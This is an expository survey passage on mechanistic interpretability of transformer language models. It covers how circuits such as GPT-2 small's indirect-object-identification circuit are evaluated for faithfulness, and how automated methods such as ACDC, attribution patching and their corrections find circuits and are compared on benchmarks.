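### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding 26 heads step by step does not show that they are enough, or that all are needed. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after knocking out every head outside C. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

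**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit C, where M is the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, knocking out K should affect the circuit and the model equally. A circuit that omits backup components can be faithful but fail this test, because the full model will keep working after a knockout that breaks the circuit.

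**Minimality** requires that for each head v in the circuit there is some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, removing v must change F substantially, even if only after some other heads have been removed.

Every head passed the minimality test, but some only barely. In the comparisons that Wang and colleagues chose, removing S-inhibition head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, while removing backup head 9.0 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41.

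The circuit did less well on completeness. It held up when Wang and colleagues knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, but not when they built K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the mismatch between the circuit and the model as large as possible. They found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. They could not explain what these sets had in common, so their account of how the model does the task is still missing something.

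A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough to judge a circuit. It has 13 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers, yet its gap to the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the larger circuit's. Random and class knockouts showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large mismatches in both circuits.

The circuit also helped predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting one about John, whose name was already repeated, lowered it to 0.4%. These results support the general account, but as Wang and colleagues admit, one could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

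### Hypotheses as sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the method into a test of any claim about which routes matter. They write the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The example from the start of this section has four paths:

output = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

A hypothesis is a set of paths claimed to be important. Those paths receive the original input, and all others receive the counterfactual one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

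proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change when all paths receive the counterfactual input)

In the example, replacing all four inputs with 0 changes the output from 12 to 0. Testing the hypothesis that f1 doesn't use f0 sets only x₃ to 0 and changes the output by 8, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 8/12, or 33%, of the full change. Testing the hypothesis that f0's direct route is unimportant changes the output by 2, so that hypothesis explains 83%. The score uses the size of each change before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure.

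Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head should attend to the "athan" that followed the earlier "N" and copy it. On the standard account, the head's key depends only on a previous token head, and its query and value come directly from the tokens concerned. An account scores 0% if it does no better than the claim that the model's two induction heads do not matter.

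| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | Information about a token may also pass through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | The match may cover the last three tokens, not just one | 55.2% |
| Final | One head may also favour tokens that tend to repeat | 73.5% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the failures of each version to develop the next. The positional version explained the queries and values much better but the keys only slightly better (55.8%, up from 53.5%), which suggested that the keys also used earlier tokens. To find out what remained unexplained, they looked at the words on which the patched model did worse. Many were names that had appeared before, such as "Newport". They concluded that head 1.5 follows a second rule, which they call parroting: some words are likely to recur whatever came just before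 them.

A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition, so a rising score is informative only if the set of paths stays small and each added path is justified. A high score also shows only that the paths are sufficient. If several components decide an answer by majority vote and normally agree, a hypothesis that includes any majority of them will score 100%, with no indication that the others exist.

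The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which makes it hard to search for hypotheses automatically. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, built paths backwards from the logits and extended only those whose effect exceeded a threshold. In GPT-2 small, this recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, its best version scored 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.25 for random choice, but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5, against 0.28 for random choice, perhaps because the larger model has too many paths for the search to cover.

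### How much the score depends on the ablation

The IOI circuit's 87% score comes from one way of ablating the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Scores rose substantially when they ablated individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average, or ablated heads at every token instead of only at the tokens where the circuit excludes them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Ablating connections at specific tokens, the setting closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

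The score depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

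Some of this variation comes from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program, so the right circuit should be indisputable. The program calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about each token's position. Replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect, because positions are the same in every prompt, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

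The choice of ablation also affects what a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. A faithfulness score can only be interpreted if the ablation is known, and scores from different ablations are not comparable.

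### Provable guarantees

One response is to require a circuit to work for a whole range of replacement values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a condition for every input in a continuous region. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network and used the verifier to check whether the two outputs always stay within a set tolerance of each other. One version of the test varies the input, and another varies the values that replace everything outside the circuit.

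In a network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits found without the verifier often failed. Only 19.2% of those found by testing sample inputs stayed within the tolerance for all slightly altered inputs, and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation passed the test with varied replacement values. Circuits found with the verifier always passed. They were larger in the input test, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

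Hadad and colleagues also show that checking components one at a time can miss unnecessary ones. Suppose a network adds u, subtracts v and adds w, where u and v are always equal. Removing u or v alone changes the output, but removing both does not. They prove that a simple greedy search avoids this problem if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds.

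Their networks were all small image models, with 8 to 72 components to choose from. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 times as many. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that proof and verification methods for circuits still work only on small models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, scaled to GPT-2 small by offering a weaker guarantee, that the circuit would stay the same if a few of the prompts used to find it changed. They repeat an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and keep only the connections it consistently selects. With 99.9% confidence, these connections would stay in the circuit after any change to the prompts up to a calculated number of additions, deletions or substitutions. On IOI, the resulting circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and still gave the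 right answer every time. The guarantee covers only stability, so it would also hold if the search made the same mistake on every subset.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved stronger properties at the scale of GPT-2 small, but only after rebuilding the model. He trained a version with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its layer normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. A circuit with three connections chose the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and each connection was necessary for some of them. The proof does not cover other prompts or the original model. In a related task, choosing the right closing bracket, the only circuit that was exactly correct on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

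## Searching a whole model with ACDC and attribution patching

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, choosing each experiment based on the results of the previous one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which is too many to test by hand. Researchers automate the search either by patching the connections one at a time, as ACDC does, or by using a gradient to estimate the effect of every patch at once.

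### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The experimenter supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. Let G be the full graph and H the part of it that the algorithm has kept so far. Edges outside H carry their values from the corrupted prompt. D(H) is the KL divergence between the predictions of G and H, averaged over the prompts.

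1. Start with H = G.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node v and list the edges that enter it, normally starting with those from later layers.
4. Remove one of these edges temporarily, which gives H′, and calculate D(H′) − D(H).
5. If this rise is smaller than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for v's other edges, then return to step 3. When no nodes remain, H is the circuit.

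Step 4 compares H′ with the current H, not with the full model, so many small rises can add up to far more than τ. The order of testing can also change the result. Take the earlier OR case, in which component C needs only one of heads A and B. Let τ be 0.1, and suppose that removing both edges raises the divergence by 2. ACDC first removes the edge from A. B still supplies the signal, so the divergence doesn't rise and ACDC leaves that edge out. Removing the edge from B then raises the divergence by 2, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit includes only one of the model's two routes. Testing B first would have kept the edge from A instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer in which an MLP layer computes the OR of two heads.

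ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, using the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as its metric instead of KL divergence. All 68 were in the earlier circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. They made up about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it. On IOI, one run found nine heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit.

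Other settings worked less well. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated the edges in known circuits from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their tests included two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one that calculates the share of "x" in a list and one that reverses a list.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompt | Task's own metric, corrupted prompt | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
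|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Share of "x" | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| List reversal | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

Replacing activations with zeros was the worst choice for IOI but gave perfect results on the compiled models. An experimenter with a new task has no known circuit to check against, so they cannot tell which setting to trust.

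ACDC also tends to miss components that hurt task performance. If the metric is logit difference, removing a negative name mover head improves the score, so the head's edges fall below the threshold and ACDC deletes them. ACDC did not recover these heads at any threshold with logit difference. It did recover them with KL divergence, but only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges, including connections to many heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

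The known circuits are an unreliable standard for judging ACDC. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues started with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had linked, then connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which produced 1,041 edges. Some of these edges probably do nothing, and other important edges may be missing, so an edge counted as ACDC's mistake could be an error in the known circuit.

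### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Finding the nine-head IOI circuit took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, using a coarser graph that did not split the heads' inputs. Runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours, even though GPT-2 small is a tiny model by current standards. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) replaced the patches with an estimate of their effects.

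Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the input to the model fixed at the corrupted prompt. Patching changes a by δ = a_clean − a_corrupted, and its true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). For a small δ, M is close to a straight line, so

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the difference in activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives the differences for every component. A single backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the gradients, because backpropagation calculates the gradient at each activation as it works back from the output.

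GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda notes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch whole layers and split up only the important ones.

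The estimate is only as good as the straight line. Take M(a) = a² and patch a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. A second-order correction adds half the second derivative times δ²:

½ × 2 × 2² = 4

This brings the total to 8, which is exact. The correction doesn't help if M(a) = max(0, a) and we patch a from −1 to 2. The function is flat around −1, and no measurement there can detect the bend at 0. The gradient and second derivative at −1 are both 0, so the estimate and the correction are also 0, although the true effect is 2.

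The choice of metric can create the same problem. If the experimenter uses noising and measures KL divergence from the clean prediction, the divergence starts at its minimum, so its gradient and the resulting estimate are zero for every component. Using logit difference as the metric avoids this.

Nanda found that attribution patching's estimates were decent for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates, which the experimenter then tests with activation patching. Overestimating a component then wastes one forward pass, but an important component that is underestimated may never be tested.

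### Components that the estimate misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such misses in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

One case where the linear estimate fails is saturated attention. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on one token, and a patch lowers that token's attention score by 10. The slope of the softmax at that point is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the linear estimate is that attention falls by about 0.1, but it actually falls almost to zero. To avoid this error, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly after each change of query or key, and use the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

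The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% makes it −9.9, and the estimated total shrinks to 0.1. To reduce the effect of such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

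They call the method with both fixes AtP*. They compared methods by counting the forward passes needed to make the estimates and then verify the most important components by real patching. Plain attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP* did better still. Most of the improvement came from the attention fix. The cancellation fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt. AtP* can still miss important components, so they also patched random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any it missed.

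### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that fixes at the patched component cannot remove most of the error. They write it as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. H depends on everything between the component and the output. In three models, they compared this network-wide curvature with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

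The network-wide term is cheap to calculate for one component, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ without constructing H. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives their reliability score:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

In the a² example the score is 4/4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate, and in this case it is. In the max(0, a) example both numbers in the ratio are 0. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is 0, so the component is flagged, but the correction cannot fix the estimate.

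On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The false alarms are acceptable if correcting the flagged components takes little compute. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components above a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28% of the compute.

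A single correction can overshoot when δ is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each. For max(0, a), five steps of 0.6 start at −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The last three starting points have a gradient of 1, so the estimate becomes 1.8, close to the true 2. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

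| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The correction works well on IOI, except in Pythia-410M, where one step doubles the error. On factual prompts it barely helps, even with five steps. Without the correction, a circuit search could miss important heads. For example, head 4.11, a previous token head in the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 small, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its rank to 12th.

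A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), uses real patches instead of second derivatives. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the estimates can be corrected by patching a small sample of components and adding the sample's median error to the other estimates. This reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on a few factual prompts cut the error in components' average effects on new factual prompts by 75–79%, without further patching. This seems more promising for factual recall than the second-order correction, though the two experiments used different models and error measures.

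### Which method finds the best circuits

Attribution patching extends easily to edges. If v reads the output of w, replacing w's output on that edge alone changes v's input by the difference in w's output, so

effect of the edge ≈ (w_clean − w_corrupted) · (gradient of M at v's input)

The same three passes give both factors for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed this method, edge attribution patching (EAP), in 2023 and reported that it outperformed ACDC, which Conmy had helped develop. Conmy and colleagues note that EAP is no better than ACDC at finding OR gates. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so both inputs to an OR gate can look unimportant.

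Hanna and colleagues (2024) added integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For max(0, a), the gradient is 0 on the first third of the path from −1 to 2 and 1 on the rest. The average gradient of 2/3 times the change of 3 gives the true effect of 2. Their version (EAP-IG-inputs) moves the model's input embeddings from one prompt to the other in about five steps. All edges share these runs, which saves compute, but no activation follows exactly the path that its own patch would take.

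Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks, prompts and models. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark tests circuits made from the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. It measures faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. One score, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Another, CPR, is the average of f itself, so higher is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and checked how well each ranking identified its edges, with 1 as a perfect score.

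| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average score on both CMD and CPR. ACDC was not tested. Surprisingly, actually patching each edge, which EAP only approximates, did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for this method because it is so slow. They also point out that accurate measurements of single-edge effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together. Better estimates of individual patches, like those of Zhang and Wang, therefore don't necessarily produce better circuits.

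*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which entries improved on these scores. One entry averaged the rankings of four methods, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43. Another re-estimated each edge's effect on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign.

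By September 2026, the method introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the leaderboard. It learns a score for each edge by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, mostly ablates the edges that score too low to fit, and adjusts the scores so that the remaining circuit does the task better. The method therefore evaluates edges in combination, unlike EAP and one-at-a-time patching. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

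That lead comes partly from the metric. An average f of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they perform the task well but do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because f has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the average. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because f rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They propose an accuracy-based alternative that gives small circuits more weight, and their method does well on that too. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining what a model does, including its harmful components.

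### Different circuits from different inputs

Each run of any of these methods returns one circuit, which papers commonly call "the" circuit for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is justified. They used a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must produce D. They kept the task fixed but varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

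The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but other results suggest that the models do not use a special mechanism to copy rare tokens. Edges found only with one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens did not disrupt the copying. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

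As in the OR example, ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

The study's tests could have detected a real difference between circuits. When small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, the tests showed circuits that differed in both structure and function, and ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The study did not examine individual token positions or features within a component, so specialisation could still exist there.

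Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components, including edges the search rejected, which can hide the problem. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, and made the circuits look more faithful and more alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected edges, trying each circuit on the other conditions before calling it specialised, and repeating the search to keep the edges that most runs select. A single run finds a set of edges that may be enough for the task, but other sets may work equally well.
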